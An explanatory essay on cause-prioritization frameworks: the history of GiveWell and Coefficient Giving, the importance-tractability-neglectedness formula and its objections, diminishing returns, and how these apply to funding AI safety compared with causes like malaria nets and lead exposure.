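# Cause-prioritization frameworks and their application to AI risk

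## What cause prioritization is and how it began

Cause prioritization is the attempt to decide which problems deserve the next unit of money or work, before deciding how to work on them. Charity evaluators, a few large donors and some philosophers developed it from about 2007 onward. Much of it consists of comparing kinds of good that nobody measures on a common scale.

A donor with $10 million might be choosing between malaria nets, lead poisoning and research on making advanced AI safe. The estimates are best for the nets. According to *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), a grant page from the American charity evaluator GiveWell, $276 million will buy 92 million insecticide-treated nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, pay part of the cost of distributing them, and avert about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death averted, so at the same rate $10 million would avert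 about 2,400 deaths.

Lead is harder to assess. *Strategic Cause Selection*, published by Coefficient Giving (the large American funder known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy), estimates that lead kills over 1.5 million people a year. Coefficient Giving (2025), published when the funder took its present name, puts the figure at around 1 million. Philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on lead before 2024, though some remedies work. After researchers found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric in 2019 and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. That fall doesn't show how many deaths were prevented. Lead also damages children's minds, so a donor has to decide how much lost mental ability is as bad as a death.

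Neither kind of number is available for AI safety research. Some of it may lower the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody will observe the reduction. Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants less informative for goals this hard to measure, and its staff rely more on qualitative comparison and ranking. It gives bioterrorism as an example of such a goal.

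With a perfect ranking of charities within each of the three fields, the donor would know the best distributor of nets, the best lead programme and the best AI safety laboratory. The donor would still not know which of them should get the money, because each ranking uses a different measure. The tenth-best organisation in one field could do more good per dollar than the best in another, and the rankings would not show it.

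### The basic concepts

A *cause* is a problem area, such as malaria or risk from advanced AI. An *intervention* is a specific programme, grant or project within it, such as a net campaign in one country. The boundaries between causes are partly a matter of convention. GiveWell once treated helping Africans avoid death and extreme debilitation as a single cause, while Coefficient Giving has a fund for lead exposure alone. The choice matters because a narrowly defined cause can look almost empty even when the broader field around it looks crowded.

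*Marginal value* is the good done by the next unit of resources, as opposed to the average good done so far. Suppose the first $10 million spent in a field averts 5,000 deaths and the second $10 million averts 1,000. The average is 3,000 deaths averted per $10 million, but a third $10 million will probably avert 1,000 or fewer. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, sets out the resulting rule that a funder should move money between its funds until an additional dollar does about the same good in each. The margin also shifts quickly. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, so another $10 million would have equalled more than a fifth of its spending in that area in 2024 and about a sixteenth in 2025.

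*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. In *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, GiveWell estimates that 46 million of the grant's 92 million nets would not otherwise be distributed. The grant therefore comes to $3 per net but $6 per additional net, and a donor should care about the second figure.

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A research grant with one chance in a hundred of averting 500,000 deaths, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 5,000 deaths averted, about twice what the nets offer. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the expected value is 500, far less than the nets offer. The donor therefore needs a reason to believe one of those two probabilities. There is a body of evidence on how well nets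 work, but for AI safety the donor has to rely mostly on the judgment of people who have thought about it.

Two more terms come from philosophy. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a collapse from which civilization never recovered would count even if people survived it. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration in deciding what we ought to do now. *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* (Beckstead and Shulman, 2013) gave an early version of the argument that links the two. On this argument, humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting very long, growing very large or living very well. If everyone's welfare counts equally, almost all the good we can do lies in that future. That future may depend heavily on how people handle new technologies over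 the next hundred years or so, and philanthropy can help them do so a little better.

Critics can question any of these steps, but I would question the last one most, because no donor will ever find out whether it was correct. The argument also isn't the only reason to fund AI safety research. Someone who cares only about people alive today can fund the same work if they think the danger is near enough and large enough.

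### From ranking charities to ranking causes

GiveWell did not compare causes at first. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded it in 2007 for donors like themselves, who wanted strong evidence but had little time to look for it. GiveWell's *Go time* (2007) lists the five causes of its first year. Two concerned Africa (preventing death and debilitation, and economic self-support), and three concerned disadvantaged people in New York City (early childhood, schooling and employment). GiveWell planned to review about five charities per cause in full and give one $25,000 grant in each, without asking whether a dollar did more good in Africa than in New York.

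GiveWell had to face the question anyway. In *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, Karnofsky (2012) recounts that the staff found convincing evidence for interventions, such as bed nets, but seldom in a particular charity's own data. Only a small set of interventions had such strong evidence, most of them in global health and nutrition. After several years of searching, GiveWell had two top charities and did not expect to find more soon. To keep finding good opportunities at a decent rate, it had to demand less proof or look beyond what existing charities were already doing.

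GiveWell had begun to loosen both in September 2011 with GiveWell Labs, a research arm open to any kind of project in any sector. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) assigned it about a quarter of the organisation's research time and reported that donors had committed at least $1 million. A few days later, *Why GiveWell Labs?* (Karnofsky, 2011) argued that newcomers to giving cannot tell where the best opportunities lie, and that the choice of sector might do more than anything else to determine how much good their giving does. A good sector can also become a worse choice as other funders enter it. Medical research for poor countries, for example, may have been an excellent choice until the Gates Foundation arrived and tried to fund the best of it.

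By 2012 this had become a named programme. GiveWell's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes how most big foundations seemed to choose their causes "from the heart" and only then work carefully on strategy and grantees. GiveWell guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from that first, least examined step. It listed four criteria for a good cause: a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, beneficiaries who lack the money or political voice to get the change by other means, few other strong philanthropists, and good results from those already present. The last two conflict slightly, as GiveWell partly acknowledges. Karnofsky reworked such criteria around 2013 into the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. The entry *ITN framework* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the later history.

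The claim that the choice of cause matters most began as a guess, and it still rests more on examples than on measurement. Coefficient Giving points out that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research funding. This is good evidence that research funding is not proportional to deaths, but it doesn't show what another million dollars would achieve in tuberculosis research, which is what a donor needs to know.

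Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give away most of their fortune. Most people told them to follow their passions, Tuna recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, but the advice "didn't get us very far". They partnered with GiveWell instead. In August 2014, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, a joint effort with Good Ventures. GiveWell said at the time that it changed the name partly because the work no longer much resembled its search for evidence-backed charities serving the global poor. The project separated from GiveWell in June 2017, shortened its name to Open Philanthropy around the end of 2019, and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. It directed over $1 billion in 2025.

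The two organisations remain close. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's, according to GiveWell (2017, last updated December 2025). Coefficient Giving is the largest funder to come out of strategic cause selection. In 2026 it raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, which include large purchases of malaria nets, from $175 million to $1 billion, and called the increase a one-off surge.

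### The research field and what is left of it

While GiveWell was starting with charities and moving to broader questions, philosophers at Oxford were starting with the fate of humanity. Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute there from 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024) reproduces parts of a final report by Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's researchers, and a reader's comment below it credits Bostrom with giving "existential risk" its principled sense of lost potential. The university faculty that housed the institute froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and declined to renew the remaining contracts in 2023, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Much of a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy went unspent because the institute could not hire. Former staff disagree about how much to blame the university and how much to blame Bostrom's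 handling of it. One offshoot, the Centre for the Governance of AI, became independent.

The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, tried to make comparing causes an academic subject. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a pledge of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. The institute called its subject global priorities research and studied it through philosophy, economics and, later, psychology. Its publications did not all take the same position. They include a defence of strong longtermism by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, and a paper by David Thorstad on mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk. The institute closed at the end of July 2025. The field has now lost its two best-known academic institutes, and more of the work happens inside or close to the organisations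 that spend the money.

Rethink Priorities is one of the remaining organisations. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford started it as a two-person team in 2018, and it now has more than 60 staff working on subjects including animal welfare, global health and AI policy. It works mainly through other organisations, by supplying research to grantmakers. Its entry in Valerie's (2026) monthly *EA Organisation Updates thread* shows that it was hiring and publishing in August 2026.

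80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to careers, where the scarce resource is a working life of about 80,000 hours. It left its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, on 1 April 2025. It has kept its name but narrowed its main focus to helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

### How AI risk entered the lists

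GiveWell's first list of priority causes did not name AI. The list, in Karnofsky's (2012) *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, included "global catastrophic risks", with climate change, nuclear proliferation and bioterrorism as examples. Climate change was moderately popular among the 82 foundations that GiveWell's staff examined, but only two worked on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other such risk. Karnofsky noted that these events are so improbable that it is very hard to tell a successful project from a failed one.

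A year and a half later Beckstead and Shulman did name advanced AI, as part of what they called an unusual view that they took seriously. When a reader asked why anyone should expect it within the century, a reply under the essay cited two surveys. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the median estimate for its arrival fell comfortably within the century. At an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, the median participant thought AI was more likely than nuclear war or engineered pandemics to cause human extinction, but that the other two were more likely to kill a billion people. People who attend such a conference are not a random sample, and the reply warned that expert opinion on these questions is not very reliable. Still, the difference between the answers mattered for what came next, because AI ranked first for a donor who cared most about extinction but not for one who was counting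 deaths.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Berger recalls in the 2026 letter that the funding felt highly speculative. The field was so small that early grants went mostly to training people and starting research centres, and at first both talent and clear strategy were scarce. The framework did not persuade everyone in charge of it. Berger, who worked on global health, doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as colleagues believed. Tuna told Stanford PACS much the same, adding that the change of mind came from watching AI progress and trusting the colleagues closest to it, not from any single argument.

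## The importance, tractability and neglectedness formula

The three criteria started as a qualitative checklist. In 2014 GiveWell Labs was using it to choose among areas of American policy, from criminal justice to zoning. For each area, Karnofsky asked in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* how much good a small, medium or large victory would do (importance), how likely a victory was (tractability), and how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals (crowdedness, the opposite of neglectedness).

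Karnofsky used these criteria to compare policy areas, without multiplying them or adding them up. The staff thought they could sort areas into three grades of importance, and had limited confidence even in those grades. They looked for areas that clearly stood out on one criterion and did at least as well on the other two as rivals that stood out in the same way. An enormously important area had to be as tractable and uncrowded as other enormously important areas, but not as tractable as an area where a political opportunity had just arisen. Karnofsky also conceded that the criteria overlap. Valuing a "large victory" requires some idea of which victories are possible, and gaps in the existing effort are a reason to expect progress.

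In 2016, Karnofsky applied the same checklist to AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, crediting it with "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". Verbal ratings like these can rank one cause above another if it does at least as well on all three criteria, but they don't help much when one cause is more important and the other is more tractable.

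### From the checklist to a formula

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, derived a formula for the expected benefit per dollar of research on a problem of unknown difficulty. The formula resembled the three-factor checklist and gave "tractability" a definite meaning. 80,000 Hours then adopted a quantitative version of the checklist, calling importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

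The derivation takes two lines. Let *I* be the good that would come from solving the whole problem, *R* the resources now going into it, and *p(R)* the share of the problem that those resources solve, between 0 and 1. The good done so far is *I* × *p(R)*. The marginal value of another dollar is the slope of that curve:

marginal value = *I* × *p′(R)*

Multiplying and dividing by *R* changes nothing, but it splits the slope into two parts:

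marginal value = *I* × [*R* × *p′(R)*] × [1/*R*]

The first factor is importance. The middle one, *R* × *p′(R)*, is tractability, the share of the problem solved by a given proportional increase in resources. The last, 1/*R*, is neglectedness, the proportional increase that one extra dollar brings. A dollar is a millionth of a $1 million field and a billionth of a $1 billion field. The EA Forum entry gives the units, which cancel:

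- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar. Suppose a disease destroys a million years of healthy life annually, and the world spends $20 million on it. If 10% more money ($2 million) would solve another 0.5% of the problem, it would save 5,000 healthy years at $400 each. The formula gives the same answer: 1,000,000 × 0.05 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.0025 healthy years per dollar, where 0.05 is 0.5% ÷ 10%.

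In practice, 80,000 Hours asks what doubling the effort would achieve, a much larger increase than one dollar. If returns diminish logarithmically, doubling the effort solves about 0.69 times *R* × *p′(R)* of the problem. The estimate then understates tractability by the same factor for every cause, so the ranking of causes doesn't change.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Causes differ so much in size and funding that the raw numbers are awkward to use. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore converts each factor into points, with two points for every tenfold difference. Since log(*ABC*) = log *A* + log *B* + log *C*, adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the factors. The table gives the main columns of its rubric. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health.

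| Points | Importance: cut in extinction risk | Importance: QALYs saved each year | Neglectedness: direct annual spending | Tractability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
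| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

A total score of 20 corresponds to about 100 QALYs a year for each extra person working on the problem, and a total of 24 to about 10,000. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on these absolute figures and uses only the differences between scores. It is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when the gap is four points or more, and considers a gap of three or less a close call.

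Even the differences between scores need discounting. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours doubts that the largest gaps its scores imply are real. An extreme score may be a mistake, and work that looks unimportant can turn out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw.

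Adding logarithmic scores can also mislead when the factors are uncertain. A donor wants the expected value of the product, which the sum of three central estimates can miss. Suppose an extinction risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Averaging the scores (14 and 16) gives 15, which corresponds to a risk of about 3%, but the expected risk is 5.5%, which scores 15.5. Correlations between the factors add further error, for instance if a problem is most likely to be large in the cases where it is also hard to solve. The essay *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* finds no general upper limit on the error from ignoring such correlations.

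### Lead exposure against AI risk

The rubric treats 100 QALYs as equivalent to saving three lives, or about 33 QALYs per life. Coefficient Giving puts deaths from lead poisoning at 1.5 million a year. At that rate, ending lead poisoning would save 50 million QALYs annually, which scores 10 + 2 × log₁₀(5) = 11.4. The middle of the estimated range for philanthropic spending before 2024 is $12.5 million, which scores 8 − 2 × log₁₀(1.25) = 7.8.

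Both scores are rough. The figure of thirty-three years is appropriate for the death of a child, but if a death from lead means losing only ten years on average, the importance score falls by about a point. Counting the damage to children's minds would raise it again. The spending figure covers only philanthropy, while the rubric is based on all direct spending, so any government programmes would lower the neglectedness score.

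Tractability is even harder to estimate. The fall in blood lead in Bangladesh followed action against only one source, so it can't be converted into a share of the world's lead poisoning. For comparison, we assume that doubling the money would solve 1% of the problem.

80,000 Hours scored AI risk in a 2017 profile by Robert Wiblin, and those scores are not current estimates. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years at 1–10% and annual funding at $10 million. He estimated that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%.

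| | Lead exposure, before 2024 | AI risk, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 11.4 | 15 |
| Neglectedness | 7.8 | 8 |
| Tractability | 4 (assumed) | 4 |
| Total | 23.2 | 27 |

AI risk scores 3.8 points higher than lead, a factor of about 80, and 3.6 of those points come from importance. The two fields had nearly the same budget. Lead would match AI risk's score only if doubling its funding solved about 80% of the problem instead of 1%.

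The importance score for AI depends on two judgments. The first is the probability of a "serious catastrophe", which is scored as though it meant extinction. The second is the rubric's exchange rate, in which cutting extinction risk by one percentage point counts for as much as saving a billion QALYs every year. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and heavily dependent on worldview, and does not fully explain how it chose them.

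The exchange rate matters more than anything else here. If only people now alive count, a 3% chance of killing all 8 billion of them amounts to 240 million expected deaths over the century, compared with 150 million from lead at its present rate. AI's advantage shrinks from eightyfold to about twofold, and it disappears if doubling the money for lead would solve 2% of the problem instead of 1%. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from a view about how much future generations count, which is built into the importance score.

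The neglectedness scores have quickly become outdated. Coefficient Giving's $157 million for technical AI safety research in 2025 would by itself lower the AI score from 8 to 5.6. Its Lead Exposure Action Fund, launched in 2024, deployed $42 million in its first year. Adding that to the earlier $12.5 million lowers the score for lead exposure from 7.8 to 6.5. With everything else unchanged, the gap between the total scores narrows to 2.7 points, which 80,000 Hours would call close.

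### Objections to the formula

The everyday meanings of importance, tractability and neglectedness overlap, which can inflate a score. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (Wiblin, 2016) described evaluators who counted one observation three times. This could easily happen with lead exposure. Its small budget makes it neglected. The small budget also partly explains why lead still kills so many people, which makes the problem look important, and why cheap remedies are still available, which makes it look tractable. High scores on all three would mostly reflect the small budget.

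Wiblin's remedy was to rate each criterion while holding the others fixed, for example by asking how tractable a cause is compared with others that are equally neglected. A reader objected that this means splitting an overall impression of a cause into three and recombining the parts, losing some information at each step. That is a fair description of many informal ratings, but the formal definition does better because it defines tractability by the effect of a *proportional* increase in resources. Large and small fields are both rated on what a doubling would achieve. If returns are logarithmic, that does not depend on how much money a field already has, so a small budget counts only once, under neglectedness.

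Keeping the factors apart still takes some care, because 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort under neglectedness. Very little money goes directly into preventing ageing, for example, but much ordinary biomedical research contributes to that goal. An evaluator who doesn't correct for this under tractability will overrate such causes, since doubling a tiny deliberate field does little when most of the progress comes from elsewhere.

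A different objection is that neglectedness is redundant. Many people take tractability to mean how much of a problem an extra dollar solves. In the notation above, that is *p′(R)*, and *I* × *p′(R)* is already the marginal value. Existing spending affects *p′(R)*, just as political opposition and the difficulty of the science do, so multiplying by neglectedness as well would count existing spending twice.

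The formal version avoids the error by defining tractability per proportional increase in resources. But anyone who knows all three factors already knows the cost-effectiveness, so splitting it up seems pointless. The best reply is that the parts are sometimes easier to estimate than the whole. Hardly anyone has a useful intuition about what $1,000 does for AI safety, but people can look up the size of the field, argue about the size of the risk, and guess what a field twice as large would accomplish. Guessing the effect of doubling the field is not obviously easier than guessing the effect of $1,000, though, because both depend on how much work the problem would take to solve. The split is therefore mainly useful for showing which part of the estimate is a guess.

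The formula is unnecessary where direct evidence exists. Estimating that malaria nets avert a death for about $4,100 did not require knowing the world's total burden of malaria or total spending on the disease. 80,000 Hours agrees that ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is sensible when the data exist and the outcomes are comparable. It intends the formula for political advocacy, original research, and fields where nobody has studied the interventions well. AI safety has fit that description for most of its history, which helps explain why the formula has mattered much more there than in malaria.

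The identity holds for any curve *p(R)*, but the advice to prefer neglected causes depends on the curve's shape. If every dollar solved the same share of a problem, *R* × *p′(R)* would grow in proportion to *R* and cancel 1/*R* exactly, so the value of an extra dollar would not depend on how much had already been spent. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a variant that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work affects the value of more work. According to the EA Forum entry, this variant also covers constant and increasing returns.

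Other critics think a cause is too coarse a unit. Donors fund interventions, and a mediocre cause may contain an excellent, overlooked one. Analysts can also manipulate the result by choosing where to draw a cause's boundaries. If a single village that no charity has reached counts as a cause, its spending is zero and 1/*R* is infinite, even though a bed net does no more good there than in the next village.

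The village is less of a problem than it looks. As long as the first dollar does only a finite amount of good, tractability falls to zero as spending does, and the product stays finite. Splitting a uniform cause into ten equal parts is also harmless, since each part has a tenth of the importance, a tenth of the funding and the same tractability. But 80,000 Hours warns that importance and spending must describe the same problem. Comparing the harm of all lead exposure with the money spent on getting lead out of turmeric, for example, would break this rule. It also warns that well-chosen narrow problems will beat broad ones, as malaria beats "global health", so comparing a narrow cause with a broad one can mislead even when the numbers are correct. As a precaution, it assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

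GiveWell (2013), in *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, defended the cause as the unit of analysis on practical grounds. It had tried to compare individual projects, but its opinions of unfamiliar ones were so volatile that a little new information could overturn them. Even to judge the Cochrane Collaboration, a medical research organisation its staff already knew well, it had to survey who else was funding the area. GiveWell also concluded that a cause without ready projects may still have room for money, because a funder may have to commit for several years before good projects appear. It defined a cause as a set of problems whose people and organisations tend to interact and which take overlapping knowledge to evaluate. For each cause, it asked what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it.

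This is a good argument for studying causes before projects, but a weaker one for ranking causes by a single number, since a funder who has learned a field well enough to find its best projects can compare those projects directly.

### How funders and researchers use the criteria now

Coefficient Giving, the funder that grew out of GiveWell Labs, still uses the three criteria but no longer weights them evenly. Over the past decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it finds difficult to assess over the medium term. A cause that looks hopeless may become tractable within a few years. The funder does not require neglectedness either, and will enter a crowded field if the problem is large enough and someone with expertise can find the gaps.

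Berger's account in Stanford Social Innovation Review differs slightly in that importance and neglectedness have both gained weight relative to tractability. The main evidence is the funder's experience with housing. In 2015 it began supporting the small "Yes In My Backyard" movement against restrictive zoning, when politicians did not treat reform as a priority. The movement has since helped pass SB 79, a Californian law that legalised apartment buildings near frequent public transport. Berger also counts the delay in funding work on lead among the organisation's largest regrets, since lead had looked very promising from the first investigations.

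Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't allow for weights, because halving tractability halves the marginal value, just as halving importance does. The new weights make sense as a judgment about measurement. If estimates of tractability are mostly noise, a funder should pull them towards the average, so that an apparent tenfold difference counts for perhaps threefold. Housing supports this up to a point, but people remember seemingly hopeless causes that succeeded more readily than those that failed, and a couple of successes can't show how often a low tractability score was right.

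80,000 Hours now makes its case mostly in words. *Our list of the most pressing world problems* still uses the same three factors, but presents the ranking as a best guess. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* compares budgets without converting them into points. For example, it compares $6–10 billion a year of philanthropy for climate change with about $1 billion for preventing pandemics. This approach gives up the arithmetic, but it also removes the appearance of precision and lets a reader dispute the budget and the size of the threat separately.

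Machine-learning researchers have applied the criteria within AI safety, where the relative weight of present and future lives matters less because the problems all concern the same kind of harm. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) rates twelve research problems from one to three dots on each criterion. For importance, three dots means that progress would directly reduce the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe. Neglectedness is judged by papers at leading conferences instead of by funding, so one dot means a top-ten research topic. For tractability, three dots means that a large effort would be highly fruitful and easy gains are obviously available.

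Anomaly detection, or getting a system to flag unusual inputs or behaviour, received three dots for importance, two for neglectedness and three for tractability. Using machine learning for cybersecurity received two dots for importance and three each for neglectedness and tractability. Value clarification, the attempt to build systems that can help people improve their own moral goals, received three dots for neglectedness but one for tractability. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, was the only problem with a single dot for neglectedness.

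The dots are ordinal, so adding or multiplying them would mean little, and Hendrycks and colleagues did neither. They called the table a rough sketch and pointed out that the coarse-unit problem returns at this smaller scale. Adversarial robustness, for example, was a popular topic, but robustness against unforeseen kinds of attack was fairly neglected. They also thought newcomers might do better on a popular problem with work ready to start than on a neglected one that lacks the basic concepts. The ranking can guide only the next researcher or so, because the neglected problems would become overcrowded if the whole community followed it.

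## Neglectedness and diminishing returns

A small budget makes a cause attractive only if later dollars achieve less than earlier ones. The usual reason to expect diminishing returns is that people do the cheapest and most useful work first. The weight neglectedness deserves therefore depends on how steeply returns fall and whether they have started falling.

### How steeply returns fall

Suppose progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the resources *R* that go into it. Total progress is then *k* × ln *R*, where *k* stands for everything that makes the problem promising apart from its budget. The marginal value is the slope of that curve:

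marginal value = *k* / *R*

Every doubling of funding produces the same amount of progress, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. If two problems have the same *k*, a dollar added to a $10 million field does as much good as $100 added to a $1 billion field.

A more general version lets the steepness vary:

marginal value = *k* × *R*^(−η)

The exponent η (eta) is roughly the percentage by which the value of the next dollar falls when the field's budget grows by 1%. If η is 0, every dollar achieves as much as the last, whatever the field's budget. If η is 0.5, total progress grows with the square root of resources. If η is 1, it grows with the logarithm of resources, and if η is above 1, it approaches a ceiling. If η is negative, each dollar achieves more than the last.

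80,000 Hours defines tractability as the effect of a proportional increase in resources, which also depends on η. Tractability varies with *R*^(1−η), so it stays constant as a field grows only if η is 1. If η is 0.5, a sixfold increase in funding lowers the neglectedness score by 1.6 points but raises the tractability score by 0.8. An evaluator who updates the budget but not the tractability score is assuming logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the EA Forum, observes that 80,000 Hours' tractability scores hardly varied between problems, which made small budgets a strong predictor of high total scores.

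There is little evidence about the true value of η. A reader of that essay cited research showing that it takes more and more researchers to double a technology's performance. The essay's author replied that each doubling is also a larger achievement than the one before. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but chips now hold about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds some 58,000 times as many transistors a year as before. Whether returns have fallen therefore depends on whether one values progress by the number of transistors added or by the number of doublings.

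AI safety has no agreed unit of output. If the unit is the share of the risk removed, returns must diminish eventually, because nobody can remove more than all of it. But the field may be nowhere near that point, so this limit doesn't show whether returns are diminishing now.

### Why returns may rise at first

Some animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, have almost nobody working on them. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, first saw this as an advantage but later saw a drawback too. A new organisation would have no existing knowledge to build on, would consist of beginners without mentors, and would have to make people care about a problem they had never heard of. Someone who wants to fund a suicide hotline would avoid these difficulties. Šimčikas considered this a minor argument, which the value of learning about a new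 cause could outweigh.

A hypothetical example shows how such set-up costs affect the formula. Suppose the share of a problem solved is *R*² / (*R*² + 100²), where *R* is the field's funding in millions of dollars. When the field has $10 million, another million solves about 0.2% of the problem. This rises to a peak of 0.65% at $58 million and falls back to 0.2% at $180 million. Another million therefore achieves about as much when the field is nearly empty as when it is crowded.

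They are not equally good for a large donor. Adding $50 million to the $10 million field solves about 25% of the problem, or 0.5% per million, because the money takes the field past the steep part of the curve. For this reason, one of Šimčikas's readers suggested defining neglectedness for an investment of a given size. A donor who spreads small grants over many empty fields may never get past the set-up costs in any of them.

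Political campaigns often face a threshold too, since a bill fails if only 49% of a legislature supports it. Donny Feng, writing on the EA Forum, makes a similar case for plant-based and cultivated meat. Advocates have helped secure over $2 billion in public funding for these products, which makes them look less neglected than campaigns for cage-free eggs. Feng argues that producers are still learning, and that fast gains will come only once they have the infrastructure to manufacture at scale. Feng may be right, but supporters of almost any expensive and disappointing project could say the same, so the claim needs evidence of falling costs.

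AI safety also needed initial investment, because it was short of talent and strategy early on. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. The first cohort under that name had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A laboratory that expands in 2026 can hire people trained with earlier grants, so the early funding made later funding more valuable. Coefficient Giving chose this example because it succeeded, so it can't show how often small early grants succeed.

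*Against neglectedness*, an EA Forum essay critical of 80,000 Hours' framework, describes the more extreme case of "clustered value problems", where almost all the benefit comes when someone completes the last piece. A vaccine is one example, and AI alignment is another if a nearly aligned system would still be disastrous. If the job takes a fixed amount of work, every hour of it is equally necessary and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

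The argument is sound when people know how much work the job takes, but if they don't, the expected returns on an all-or-nothing problem can still diminish logarithmically. Suppose a donor thinks the total cost lies between $10 million and $10 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely to contain it. Increasing funding from $10 million to $100 million then has a one-in-three chance of finishing the job. Increasing it from $1 billion to $10 billion has the same chance but costs a hundred times as much.

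### How much money AI safety now has

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts it on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The funder's separate total of $46 million for 2024 covers only technical safety research, so comparing it with the $1 billion would make a sixfold rise look like a 22-fold one.

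The most detailed count of funding for the whole field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a charity funding platform. Its estimates for 13 funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain because it includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, and $200 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, based on a target that Longview has since removed from its website. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another. For Coefficient Giving, the 2025 figure is $409 million because Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's funds from the public grants database instead of using the $351 million series.

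These totals exclude AI companies' own safety work, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guesses that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Coefficient Giving's annual letter, such jobs at big companies can pay millions of dollars a year. Assuming 300 people at $2 million each, the work would cost $600 million, bringing the field to roughly $2.5 billion in 2026. Both the headcount and the average pay are guesses, and the estimate leaves out computing power. *How much of AI labs research is safety* measures the share of the companies' published research that concerns safety, but warns that this may have little to do with their real effort.

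Spending on AI capabilities is far larger. Anthropic alone has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary of the company's stock market filing. Those commitments presumably cover many years, and much of the computing will serve customers, but 1% of them would still be $8 billion, over four times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

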